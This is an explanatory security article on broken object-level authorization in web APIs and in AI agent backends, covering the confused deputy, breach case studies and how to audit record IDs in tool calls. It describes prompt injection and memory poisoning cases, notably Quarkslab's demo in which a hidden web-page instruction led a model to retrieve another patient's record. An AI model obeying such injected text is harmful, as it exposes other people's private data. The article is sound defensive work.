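# Broken Object-Level Authorization and the Record IDs That AI Agents Supply

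## What a record ID proves, and what it does not

Broken object-level authorization (BOLA) is a security flaw in which a server acts on a record ID without correctly checking whether the user may perform the requested action on that record. A record ID is a value that names one stored object, such as an order number, a ticket number or an account number. Developers know the flaw best from web APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. For example, a customer logs in properly, sends a request containing another customer's order number, and receives that customer's order. OWASP, a volunteer security community, ranked BOLA first among API risks in *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019), and ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* lists it first again in the next edition.

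The same decision now arises in software built around AI agents. An agent here is a language model with access to tools. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, which often include record IDs, and ordinary server code runs the function.

For example, a shop has a support agent on its website. Alice owns order ORD-1001 and Bruno owns order ORD-2001. The agent has a tool, `get_order(order_id)`, which returns the items, delivery address and payment status of one order. Alice logs in and opens a chat, which makes her the requesting user, the person the agent acts for. The agent then calls `get_order("ORD-2001")`. The question is whether the server returns Bruno's address. It does not matter yet how his order number got into the call, which could have been through a typo.

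### Three decisions about one request

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Alice's password, or the session token her browser received when she logged in, ties the request to her account but doesn't determine what she is allowed to do.

Function-level authorization determines which operations a user may perform. Every customer of a shop may look up an order, for example, but only staff may export the whole order book. Without this check, a customer who discovers the name of a staff function can call it. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* traces that failure to APIs that rely on the client program to call only the functions its user is allowed to use.

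Object-level authorization means deciding whether a user may perform a given action on a particular record. Alice may read ORD-1001 but not ORD-2001. OWASP recommends this check for every API endpoint that receives an object's ID and does anything with the object, and its wording covers the requested action as well as the object. The action is easy to overlook. Suppose Alice's sister has shared an order with her so that Alice can track the parcel. Alice may read that order and, like all customers, may use the shop's `cancel_order` function. Even together, these permissions do not let her cancel her sister's order.

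Here is a handler for `get_order` that authenticates the user, checks her access to the function, and stops there:

```
function get_order(session, order_id):
    user = authenticate(session)
    require user.may_call("get_order")
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", order_id)
```

Given Alice's session and Bruno's order number, this code returns Bruno's order. Palo Alto Networks describes this flaw, BOLA, as authorization that checks whether a user can access the function but not whether they have permission on the object.

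A reviewer could easily pass the code. The question mark in the query is a placeholder that stops anyone from inserting database commands through `order_id`, so a developer wary of that attack may think the input is safe. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a similar example, which fetches an invoice by number through a properly parameterized query. The server accepts any invoice number in a request, but the developer assumed that only the current user's numbers would arrive because the page lists no others.

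The repair is one more condition:

```
function get_order(session, order_id):
    user = authenticate(session)
    require user.may_call("get_order")
    order = db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ?",
        order_id, user.id)
    if order is empty: return "not found"
    return order
```

The condition on `owner_id` is an ownership check, the server-side test that links a record to the requesting user. It is reliable only because `user.id` comes from the authenticated session. If the handler read `user.id` from the request instead, a caller could pass the check by sending the ID of Bruno's record together with Bruno's user ID.

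The simplest such test checks whether the user owns the order. A shop that lets customers share orders, or lets supervisors see their region's orders, needs a test that also accounts for sharing and roles. Some frameworks let a developer build the link into the lookup itself, so that the code searches only the records tied to the user, roughly `user.orders.find(order_id)`. GitHub's *Insecure direct object reference* describes this as the company's usual practice and says that using it consistently can reduce accidental exposure. The flaw returns if even one handler bypasses this lookup and queries the orders table directly.

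### IDOR, BOLA and CWE-639

An auditor will meet this flaw under several names, and the people who maintain the names do not fully agree on their borders.

Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) is the older web term. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Insecure Direct Object Reference* (2007) defines a direct object reference as a reference to an internal object, such as a file, directory, database record or key, that a developer exposes in a URL or form field. The reference is insecure when no access control check protects the object. OWASP gives the example of a bank that uses the account number as its database key and includes that number in its web pages. OWASP adopted the name BOLA for its 2019 API list, shifting the emphasis from the exposed reference to the missing authorization decision. This emphasis is more useful to someone writing a fix, because a shop usually has to show customers their order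 numbers.

MITRE's CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", applies where a system's authorization does not stop one user from reaching another user's record by changing the key that identifies it. Vulnerability databases attach such codes to individual findings, often alongside another name for the weakness. For instance, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in a WordPress shop plugin with "Insecure Direct Object Reference" in its title and CWE-639 as its classification.

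Many practitioners treat IDOR and BOLA as synonyms, as *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* does. MITRE is more careful. It considers IDOR broader than CWE-639 because OWASP's term also covers path traversal, in which a manipulated file path leads out of the permitted directory. It finds "some overlap" between CWE-639 and BOLA. In a maintenance note from April 2026, MITRE suspects, but does not establish, that IDOR may be part of BOLA, which also covers objects that a request does not reference directly. It calls for more research into how the industry uses the terms. The distinction does not matter for the `get_order` handler, because all three labels fit it and the same added condition fixes it.

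CISA and OWASP use "object-level" differently, which can mislead a reader of audit findings. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory by CISA and Australian and American partner agencies, uses "object-level IDOR" only when a user can modify or delete an object they should not have access to. If Alice reads Bruno's order, the advisory would class that as "horizontal IDOR", which is access to another user's data at the same level of privilege. OWASP counts both reading and deleting as failures of object-level authorization. CISA's definition of IDOR also includes systems that fail to authenticate the caller, whereas MITRE expects the attacker will usually have logged in.

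### The compiler and the billing file

The confusion in the broken handler is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to its own file, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the operators gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to any file in SYSX.

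The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler held the license, the operating system opened the file, and debugging text overwrote the billing records.

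According to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and the check succeeded. The system did not check whether the user could. The user had no right to write to the file, (SYSX)BILL, and typing its name neither required that right nor granted it. The name only designated the file. The authority to act on it came from the compiler's license, and the compiler had no way to specify that the license was for writing statistics and the user's own rights were for writing debugging output. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on a target chosen by someone who lacks that authority.

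Hardy rejected the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the code was older than that directory name, and some users had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He also argued that the code for debugging output had been correct when it was written. It became wrong when the operators added the license, and to notice this they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. A backend can go wrong in the same way without a change to its queries. A lookup by order number is harmless while the database restricts each user to her own rows. If a developer later connects the same code through an account that can read every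 row, the lookup exposes every order.

Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let a program "switch hats" to declare whose authority it was using. Under the user's hat, the request to open (SYSX)BILL would have failed. The corrected `get_order` handler takes the same approach. The backend's database account can read all orders, but the condition on `owner_id` limits the handler to orders Alice may see. Hardy was dissatisfied with hats because some applications soon needed more than two, and because files were not the only things that needed protection. His complaint also applies to a backend with many handlers, each of which must use the right authority for each record. This is a reason to build the check into shared code rather than omit it.

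Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that carry their own access rights. In his design, a capability both identifies a file and authorizes the compiler to write to it. The compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give, and so could not have directed the compiler to write there. Hardy had a stake in the argument because he worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities. He also held that capabilities must be the foundation of a system and that adding them to older mechanisms sometimes made matters worse, but the distinction between identifying a file and having the right to write to it does not depend on that larger claim.

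In the shop, a capability might be a tracking link with a long random token, which the server has recorded as permission to read ORD-1001. Presenting the token both identifies the order and shows the right to read it. The drawback is that anyone who receives the link from Alice can read the order too.

Making an order number hard to guess does not make it a capability. CISA recommends replacing exposed IDs with long random identifiers, but adds that these should not serve as security capabilities. Random numbers would keep Alice from finding Bruno's order by counting upwards, but they would not help once she had the number from a forwarded email. If the server treats knowing the number as permission, the shop is in effect printing a capability on its packing slips. A digital signature, which MITRE lists among the mitigations, lets the server detect tampering with the number, but it does not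 show that the shop issued the number to Alice unless the signed data also names her.

### Inside a tool call

For each tool, the developer gives the model a schema, a short description of the function and the arguments it takes:

```
name:        get_order
description: Look up one order by its number.
arguments:   order_id (text, in the form ORD-0000)
```

When the conversation calls for a lookup, the model produces a tool call, structured output in which it names the function and supplies the arguments:

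```
{ "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_id": "ORD-2001" } }
```

Producing this text does not affect the order system. The application around the model parses the text, checks it against the schema and passes the argument to the tool handler, the server code that carries out the call. The handler queries the database and returns a result. The application adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write its reply to Alice.

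The comparison with the schema is what CISA calls syntactic validation, which tests whether a value has the right type, length and characters. ORD-2001 passes, but so does every other order number in the shop, so passing does not show that the requester is authorized to access the order.

The authority to read a record comes from the credential that the handler uses to open the database. This is commonly a service credential, a key or account that belongs to the backend and can reach many users' records. Like the compiler with its home files license, the handler then holds a broad right of its own and receives from outside the name of the thing to use it on. A handler can instead pass Alice's own login token to an order service that checks ownership. The call for ORD-2001 then fails at the order service, even though the tool call is identical in both cases.

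The handler has to get Alice's identity from her login session, by a route that does not pass through the model. Adding a second argument, `user_id`, to the schema would not prove who is asking, because the model would fill in that argument too. The handler would be comparing the order's owner with a user ID, when the model had supplied both the user ID and the order number. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives web developers the corresponding advice, to use IDs stored in the session object rather than IDs that the client sends. An order number cannot always come from the session, because Alice may have several orders and has to indicate which one she means. She, or the model on her behalf, must be free to name an order, and the server must then decide whether she may see it.

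The order number in the tool call only identifies a record, wherever the model got it. A model that had compared Alice's name with the order's owner would produce the same call as one that had copied the number from an email. The handler can use the number to find the row for ORD-2001, but Alice's right to see that row depends on her session and the row's `owner_id`, neither of which is in the tool call.

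## Why web APIs that trusted client-chosen IDs failed

Web developers have had a published fix for this flaw since at least 2007. That year's OWASP Top 10 showed a shopping-cart query that selected a cart by its number alone, then the same query with a second condition that matched the user's ID from the session. OWASP called the flaw very common and "largely untested". As an example of real damage, it cited a case from 2000, when a user of an Australian Taxation Office website changed the company tax number in a page's URL, collected the details of around 17,000 companies, and emailed the companies about it.

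Although the fix is small, the problem persisted, more because of how people build and test web software than because the code is difficult.

### The flaw on OWASP's lists since 2007

OWASP's *Top 10 2010-A4-Insecure Direct Object References* (2010) and *Top 10 2013-A4-Insecure Direct Object References* (2013) both ranked the flaw fourth and rated it common, easy to exploit, easy to detect and moderate in impact. In 2017 OWASP merged the entry into a wider category, Broken Access Control, according to an editor's note in SANS's *US and Australian Government Agencies Urge Check Web App Access Permissions* (2023). The wider category also covers other failures, such as a staff function that any customer can call. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suspected Until Inspected* that this category has ranked first since 2021, and it kept that place in the 2025 edition. ISACA explains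 that OWASP decided in 2019 that the growing use of APIs called for a separate list. The flaw regained its own entry on that list, under the name BOLA, and ranked first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions.

The fourth-place and first-place rankings are for different categories on different lists, so they don't show a climb. Reports on bug-bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, are better evidence that the problem has lasted. Yang and colleagues note that valid IDOR reports on these platforms keep rising while reports of injection and cross-site scripting decline. In those two attacks, an attacker's text runs as commands in a database or in another user's browser. Much of the defence against them is generic. For example, a database library that keeps commands separate from values protects a shop and a hospital equally well, because it doesn't depend on what an order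 or a patient is.

In late 2026 GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* listed 5,491 vulnerabilities under CWE-639, but this count is hard to interpret. Many of the entries concern published products, such as WordPress plugins, whose users need to know which version to install. A company that fixes its own private API has no new version to announce and usually no reason to file an entry. Each entry also counts once, whether the flaw exposed one plugin's settings or a bank's entire archive, and analysts may file the same mistake under a different code, such as the one for missing authorization. The total also depends on how hard people look. Patchstack, which collects reports about WordPress plugins, filed 3,310 vulnerability records of all kinds in 180 days. Nobody knows how many endpoints the people who found these flaws examined, so the count gives neither a failure rate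 nor a trend.

### Why developers kept leaving out the check

An API usually stores little about what each client is doing. A website that builds its pages on the server can store in Alice's session that she has ORD-1001 open, so her "cancel" button doesn't need to send the order number. A phone app keeps that information on the phone and sends the order number with every request. Developers like this arrangement because any server in a group can then answer any request. But because the client names the record each time, the server has to check each time whether the user may access it. A team that wrote both the app and the API can easily forget this because its app requests only the user's own orders, but other software can also send requests to the API.

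CISA and its partner agencies describe a case from October 2021 in which a group of "stalkerware" apps, which secretly monitor the phones they are on, all sent their data to the same servers. A flaw in those servers exposed text messages, call records, photos and locations from hundreds of thousands of devices. The missing authorization check belonged on the servers, so rewriting any one of the apps would not have fixed the flaw.

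By contrast, frameworks supply login, which works in much the same way everywhere, and a developer can often require it for a whole application with one setting. But no framework can come with the rule that a customer may read the orders she placed, or that a nurse may read the charts on her own ward but not on the next one. Australian and American agencies wrote in a joint advisory in July 2023 that the flaw is hard to prevent outside the development process because each use case is unique and a "simple library or security function" cannot mitigate it. A library can apply an ownership rule, but someone who understands the application has to write the rule. CISA and its partners therefore ask developers to check authorization on every request that reads sensitive data, or that changes or deletes any data. Some of their other advice is less relevant, such as using memory-safe programming languages,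 since the broken `get_order` handler would return Bruno's order in any language.

A developer can also write a check that tests the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues set four conditions for a sound check. It must test the logged-in caller's permissions, cover the same object the code then uses, end the request when it fails, and be strict enough for the action, so that permission to read does not authorize a deletion. They found a flaw in a business-intelligence platform that violates the second condition. The platform lets users revoke personal access tokens, which are credentials that scripts use to call its API. Before deleting a token, the code uses a permission library to check whether the caller may delete tokens belonging to a given user. But it takes that user's identity from the caller's account instead of the stored token, so the check always passes, and the code deletes whichever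 token the request named. A developer could fix this by loading the stored token first and checking whether the caller may delete tokens belonging to its actual owner.

Developers must repeat this check wherever code touches a record. Suppose a backend has 40 endpoints that accept a record ID, and its developers get the check right 98% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 endpoints check correctly is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. The backend is therefore more likely than not to have at least one gap, which is all an attacker needs.

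FOSSBilling, an open-source billing system, had such a gap within a single function. According to its entry in GCVE, a customer could open a support ticket that referred to an order, but the code checked who owned the order only if the ticket asked for an upgrade. A customer could attach a ticket to a stranger's order, and staff might then have cancelled the wrong one. The developers fixed this in version 0.8.0. Even Zitadel, a product that manages identities for other software, had a flaw of this kind, according to the same catalogue. Part of its beta API let certain administrators of one tenant (a customer organisation on a shared service) read and change another tenant's name and domains.

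Yang and colleagues report that their detection tool found 112 previously unknown, exploitable access-control flaws in popular open-source applications, including Gitea and Grafana. The count is self-reported, and the only confirmation they name came from the developers of Mattermost, a workplace chat program.

The agencies' advice to deny access by default works well against forgotten checks. Shared code can refuse any request whose handler has not made an authorization decision. A forgotten check then produces an error that a developer will probably notice when first trying the endpoint, whereas without the default the endpoint would appear to work.

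### First American and the emailed link

Many developers assumed that users would request only the records a page linked to. MITRE's invoice example illustrates this assumption, and OWASP warned against it in 2007. Hunt's *OWASP Top 10 for .NET developers part 4* describes people who similarly relied on secrecy when they put confidential documents and webcams online and told nobody the address.

First American, the second-largest title insurer in the United States, also relied on emailed links. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) describes EaglePro, an application that staff and title agents used to share documents about a property sale. EaglePro emailed the recipient a link, and anyone with the link could open the documents without logging in. Until May 2019 the links never expired. Each link contained a document number,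 and the company numbered its documents in sequence, so changing the number brought up someone else's document. The server didn't check who was asking or whether that person had any part in the sale.

The numbers gave access to a repository that held more than 850 million documents by May 2019, including bank statements, tax records and images of drivers' licences. Not all of them were sensitive. In April 2018, when the repository held 753 million documents, staff had marked 65 million as containing private information. In a random sample of 1,000 unmarked documents, 30% contained private information, which would mean about 206 million more. These figures count the documents outsiders could have opened, not the number they did open. The department accepted that encrypting the files would not have prevented the exposure. Encryption protects stored files from someone who steals the disk, but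 this server sent readable documents on request.

The company's own testers found the flaw in December 2018. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, they looked at ten of the exposed documents, found nothing private in them, and recommended a further review that nobody carried out. The company rated the flaw as medium severity, but a manager accidentally entered it as low. The flaw was still unfixed when a journalist made it public in May 2019. If roughly a third of the repository was sensitive, a random sample of ten would have contained no sensitive documents less than 2% of the time, so the ten were probably a poor sample. An auditor would do better to rate such a flaw by everything the server can return, which here was the whole repository.

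The department's account consists of allegations. Newsday reported that First American later agreed to pay New York $1 million. In a separate case about its disclosures to investors, the company agreed to pay a $487,616 penalty without admitting or denying the findings of the SEC, the federal securities regulator (SEC, 2021).

### The Postal Service and the login

After the exposure, First American's security staff recommended limiting EaglePro to logged-in users, but senior management rejected the idea. Requiring a login would have helped, but it would not have been enough, since a US Postal Service API had always required one and still failed.

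KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, reported that any logged-in user of usps.com could query an API for the account details of some 60 million other users. The API belonged to Informed Visibility, a service businesses use to track their mailings. The exposed details included email and street addresses, phone numbers, user IDs and account numbers. Callers did not need to know an account number, because the API accepted searches by other details, such as an email address, and many of its functions accepted a wildcard, a search term that matches every record. The API also let users request changes to other people's accounts, although an attempt to change an email address first triggered a confirmation message.

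Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told the site that the API should have checked that the account requesting the data had permission to read it. As far as he could tell, the API checked only that the user had logged in.

The Postal Service fixed the API in November 2018, after the site contacted it. The researcher who found the flaw said he had reported it more than a year earlier and received no answer. The Postal Service said it had no information that anyone had used the flaw to exploit customer records. That statement is less reassuring because the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Informed Visibility Vulnerability Assessment* (2018), published the month before the fix, found that some of the system's databases kept no audit logs. Without those logs, the Postal Service could not fully reconstruct what had happened after a compromise. It is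 unclear whether those databases held the exposed accounts.

The inspector general's audit also shows how a review can miss this flaw by checking the wrong things. The auditors compared the settings of 13 servers with the Postal Service's standard configuration and ran a scanner against the web application. They concluded that its encryption and authentication were secure overall, apart from three weaknesses in communication protocols, which management fixed by upgrading. KrebsOnSecurity remarked that the auditors seemed to have overlooked the exposed accounts. Their conclusion about authentication may still have been right, because a login system can correctly verify who a user is even if the API behind it doesn't check whether that user is allowed to see the data it returns.

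Developers' own tests often miss the flaw because they involve only one user. A typical test logs in as Alice, creates an order, fetches it and compares the result with what she entered. `get_order` passes with or without the ownership check, because every order in the test database belongs to Alice. A missing check shows up only if the database also contains an order of Bruno's and the test requests it as Alice. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* describes a similar manual test, in which the tester notes the values a restricted user may access and then tries others. Automated scanners are poor substitutes because they seldom have information about which user owns each record.

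### What random IDs can and cannot prevent

Random IDs are effective against guessing. The order numbers in the shop's schema have four digits, so a program that sends ten requests a second can try all 10,000 in about 17 minutes. Adding digits helps only if most of the numbers remain unused. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that a First American document link contained a nine-digit number. There are a billion such numbers, and if 850 million of them identified documents, about 85% of random guesses would have found one. Such a search would also have been hard to notice, because CISA and its partners advise watching for the error codes that often accompany enumeration, and a search in which most requests succeed produces few errors.

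A universally unique identifier (UUID) is a 128-bit value that software can generate without consulting a central register. In the random version, the format fixes six of the bits and leaves the other 122 to chance. That allows 2^122 values, or about 5.3 × 10^36. If there are N possible values and K of them name real records, a person guessing at random needs about N/K attempts, on average, to find the first one:

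```
N = 2^122          ≈ 5.3 × 10^36 possible IDs
K = 10,000         = 10^4 orders in the shop
N / K              ≈ 5.3 × 10^32 attempts
at 10^9 attempts per second:
                   ≈ 5.3 × 10^23 seconds
                   ≈ 17 quadrillion years
```

No shop's server could answer a billion requests a second, so the real wait would be even longer. The calculation applies only to random UUIDs. An older version of UUID combines the time with the address of the computer's network card, which lets someone who has one ID narrow down the IDs created around the same time.

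The calculation also depends on the attacker having to guess, and often she doesn't. People and programs use record IDs to refer to records, so the IDs get shared. The Postal Service's API returned user IDs and account numbers in its search results, so making them random would not have stopped a caller who could search. First American put its document numbers in emails, which people forward. Its testers found that Google had already indexed more than 5,000 of the exposed documents. An ID in a web address also often ends up in the browser's history and the server's logs, where support staff or an outside monitoring company may see it. The tax number in the Australian case was never secret, since businesses put it on their invoices.

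Someone who loses the right to see a record may still know its ID. Suppose Alice's sister shares an order with her and later stops. Alice still has the order's UUID in an old message, and a server that relies on the UUID alone will keep showing her the order. Shutting Alice out would require giving the order a new ID and updating every system that refers to it. With an ownership check, the server only has to delete the entry that records the sharing. The access token in the example from Yang and colleagues also had a UUID, and any logged-in user who learned it, even one from another tenant, could delete the token.

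Official advice has not always distinguished guessable IDs from missing authorization checks. In 2007, OWASP said the "best protection" was to avoid exposing references, and recommended checking authorization if a developer had to expose one. The 2023 advisory states that these flaws typically exist because an ID "is exposed, passed externally, or easily guessed". Those are the conditions in which a missing check does harm, but the advisory's formal definition identifies the flaw as the failure to check the user properly.

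Both documents also recommend indirect reference maps. In one design, the server keeps a separate numbered list for each session. When Alice asks for order 1, the server looks up the first entry on her list. No number she sends can lead to Bruno's order because the server put only her records on the list, which amounts to checking ownership in advance. The advisory's version uses random values, which don't give this protection if the same value works for every user.

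Random IDs are still worth using as a second barrier because they limit how much one missing check exposes. If First American had used them, a customer with one link could have opened the documents behind it but could not have worked through the rest of the repository. Anyone searching Google could still have opened the documents it had indexed.

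## What changes when a model chooses the ID

In the web cases above, a client program sent the record ID, but in an agent backend a model supplies it and may have taken it from text that neither the user nor the developer has read. An auditor needs to know whether the server checks that the requesting user may access that record, and who could have chosen the ID.

### Tracing one ID to the database

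Suppose Alice writes to the shop's agent, "My parcel is late. Is this a known problem?" The agent calls a tool named `search_tickets`, which returns several support tickets about late parcels. One of them is Bruno's and mentions ORD-2001. The agent then calls `get_order("ORD-2001")`, perhaps to compare delivery dates. An auditor who finds that call in a log can trace it in six steps:

1. Copy the exact record ID from the tool call.
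2. Search everything the model had received before the call, and note each place where the ID appears.
3. For each place, write down who could have put the ID there.
4. Follow the ID from the tool call to the database. At each hop, name the credential in use and the records it can reach.
5. Find the code that links the record to the requesting user, and confirm that it takes the user's identity from the session.
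6. Follow the result to wherever the agent sends it, and note who can read it there.

The search in step 2 requires a log of the model's full input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests keeping such a log along with records of tool and API calls. If the ID appears in two places, the auditor can't tell from the log which one the model used and should keep both as possible sources.

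In the simplest case, the ID comes from the user's own message. Alice may have typed her order number correctly, got a digit wrong, or entered Bruno's number out of curiosity. In the example, the number came from an earlier tool result, in text that Bruno wrote.

An ID can also come from an email, PDF or web page that the agent retrieves, and the author may have no account at the shop. The document may contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model follows as an instruction although its author had no right to give one. A document without an injection can also lead the model to the wrong ID, for instance if a supplier's email quotes the wrong order by mistake.

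Stored memory is harder to trace. Some applications save notes from one conversation and add them to the model's input in later ones. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) constructs a scenario in which a malicious web page causes a user's browser to write a false entry into an assistant's memory. The entry has no effect until the model retrieves it, possibly in an unrelated session. The auditor therefore has to find out when and how the application saved the note, because the conversation that used it may not show who wrote it.

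If the ID appears nowhere in the input, the model probably miscopied it or made it up. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, points out that an ordinary API client has usually just fetched the ID it sends, whereas a model may fill in a plausible UUID that doesn't exist. He recommends plain integers because agents make fewer errors with them. However, the remaining errors are worse for authorization. An invented UUID almost never matches a real record, so the server finds nothing. But if a shop has used all 10,000 of its four-digit order numbers, any four-digit number the model invents will match a real order, nearly always someone else's.

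Some research systems automatically record where arguments come from. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for authorizing tool calls, can label each argument as coming from the user, the model, or the output of a named tool. An audit needs more detail than the tool's name, because `search_tickets` returns text that any customer may have written. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a schema can mark an argument as a selector, which picks a record, but that the policy must still consider how the agent got the value. Step 6 follows *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that recommends recording a single chain of sources, arguments, outputs and whatever later uses those outputs.

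For Alice's question, the credentials might look like this:

| Hop | Credential in use | Records it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's browser to the application | Alice's login session | Alice's own |
| Application to ticket search | The helpdesk's service credential | Every customer's tickets |
| Model to application | None, because a tool call is only text | None |
| Application to the `get_order` handler | Alice's session, if the application passes it on | Alice's own |
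| Handler to the database | The shop's database account | Every order |

The trace shows a problem before the call to `get_order`. The ticket search ran under a credential that can read every ticket, and it returned Bruno's without checking who was asking. The order lookup can be safe only if the application passes on Alice's session in the fourth row. Without that session, the handler has no user to compare with the order's owner.

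Products let administrators choose which credential an agent uses. In Workato, a workflow-automation product, an agent's access depends either on a connection its builder configured or on the end user's identity, according to the documentation in *Agent Studio security*. ServiceNow, whose software many organisations use to handle support tickets, offers a similar choice for its Now Assist agents. According to *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever invoked it. An administrator can instead assign an "AI user", an account with fixed roles, which lets the agent complete tasks that the invoking user's roles would not allow.

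A separate access control list determines who may invoke the agent. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that customers often mistake this list for a limit on what the agent does while running. According to the same page, if a workflow runs as an AI user and calls an agent, ServiceNow checks the agent's access list against the AI user, not against the person who started the workflow. An auditor who examined only that call would find a valid account with suitable roles and no sign of the person who started the workflow.

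### The model as one more client

There is a good case that none of this changes the flaw. A web server should never have trusted an ID just because a particular program sent it, and a model is another program whose output the server should distrust.

In *Agents Turn Broken Auth Into a Breach at Machine Speed*, Lane (2026) argues that the vulnerability is the same and only the caller and its speed are new. He mainly discusses agents that call a company's API from outside. His example of the old flaw is the 2022 breach at Optus, an Australian telecoms company, where an API with insufficient authorization exposed millions of customers' personal data. He thinks agents will make such breaches worse because they remove the tedium of trying one ID after another.

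A short script could already try all of the shop's order numbers in 17 minutes, so an agent's speed matters less than it might seem. Lane argues more convincingly that a carelessly built agent with no malicious purpose can send thousands of requests a second and retry after every error, and that the server can't distinguish this from an attack while it is happening. He recommends checking authorization at the object level on every request, for every record.

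Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reach much the same conclusion about models built into web applications. They examine eight classic web flaws and find that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already weak, rather than creating the weakness. For IDOR, they hold that the core vulnerability is unchanged, although asking for a record in ordinary language can make it easier to exploit. David C concludes that designers should expect prompt injection to do as much harm as giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Web developers should already assume that attackers have direct access to their APIs.

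Web frameworks supply the login and leave the ownership rule to someone who knows the application, and agent frameworks divide the work in a similar way. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. After a model produces a tool call, none of the three checks the actual argument values and refuses by default before the call runs. They restrict which tools a model can call, or what form the arguments take, and leave the rest to the developer. The audit reports no exploit and treats this as a documented design choice.

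### Quarkslab's medical assistant

To show where the fix belongs, the security company Quarkslab built a small application with a fictional medical assistant that lets patients ask about their own records. The researchers logged in as John Doe, patient 1, and tried to obtain the record of patient 2. The application has two chat endpoints, `/api/chat` and `/api/chat-secure`. Both use the same database, but only the second authorizes the tool's access to a patient's record.

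On the first endpoint, the model supplies a patient ID and the tool fetches whatever record has that ID. When the researchers asked for patient 2's history, they received it. They then added a sentence to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, saying that it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when they gave the model a web page that was supposedly about a diabetes study and contained a hidden instruction to retrieve patient 2's history, the model followed the instruction and the tool returned the record.

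The secure version compares the requested patient ID with the user ID in the login session before fetching anything. Quarkslab also shows a shorter version that takes no patient ID and uses the ID in the session instead. After fixing the tool, the researchers restored the original, weaker system prompt and repeated the hidden instruction, and the tool rejected the request.

This was a home-made application running Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so it provides little evidence of how often a current model would follow the hidden instruction. The result for the fixed tool doesn't depend on the model's age, because server code makes the comparison and refuses the request. The printed function compares a variable, `patient_id_int`, that it never defines. The extract probably omits a line that converts the ID from text to a number. Anyone reusing the code will need that line, because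 in Python the text "1" does not equal the number 1, and comparing them directly would lock patients out of their own records.

### Where the comparison with a web client breaks down

The broad credential behind the handler isn't new, since the shop's database account could read every order long before the shop had an agent. But agents add places where the user's identity can get lost. The tool handler may run on a separate server that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for discovering and calling tools. If the only credential that server receives is the application's key, it can't distinguish Alice's requests from Bruno's. Its developer can't add an ownership check until the application also sends the user's identity in a form the server can verify.

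The model also receives IDs that a person using a browser would not see. A web page shows the fields its designer selected, while a tool often returns the whole record as structured data, including the IDs of linked orders, accounts and tickets. These IDs, random or not, go into the model's input, and it can use them in its next call.

A larger difference is that, with an agent, the person who chooses the record can be different from the person logged in. In the usual picture of BOLA, they are the same. In *AuthProbe* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting the flaw in recruitment APIs, the adversary holds a valid session and uses it to request someone else's record. With an agent, Alice is logged in, but the order number came from Bruno's ticket. In another case, it could come from a stranger's email. The stranger needs no account, and Alice may have asked an ordinary question.

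A company should respond differently to a refused request when an agent chose the ID. On a website, a customer whose session requests fifty other people's orders is probably attacking the site. With an agent, the same log entries might come from a badly filtered ticket search. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because they can reveal an attack early. That advice is still sound, but the shop should find out where the agent got the IDs before it suspends Alice's account.

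In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out that the web pattern, in which a server accepts an ID and validates it, rests on the assumption that the client's code determines the ID. An attacker would then have to change the code or steal the user's credential to influence it. When a model chooses the ID, the choice depends on everything in the model's input, including text from outsiders. The paper adds that the same input may produce different choices on different occasions, so a series of successful tests can put an upper bound on how often the model chooses wrongly but can't rule out errors.

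They conclude that the classic remedies for a confused deputy fail because they rely on the deputy to identify whose authority it is using. That is true of the model, but the `get_order` handler is ordinary code and can still check whether Alice has rights to an order, regardless of why the model requested it.

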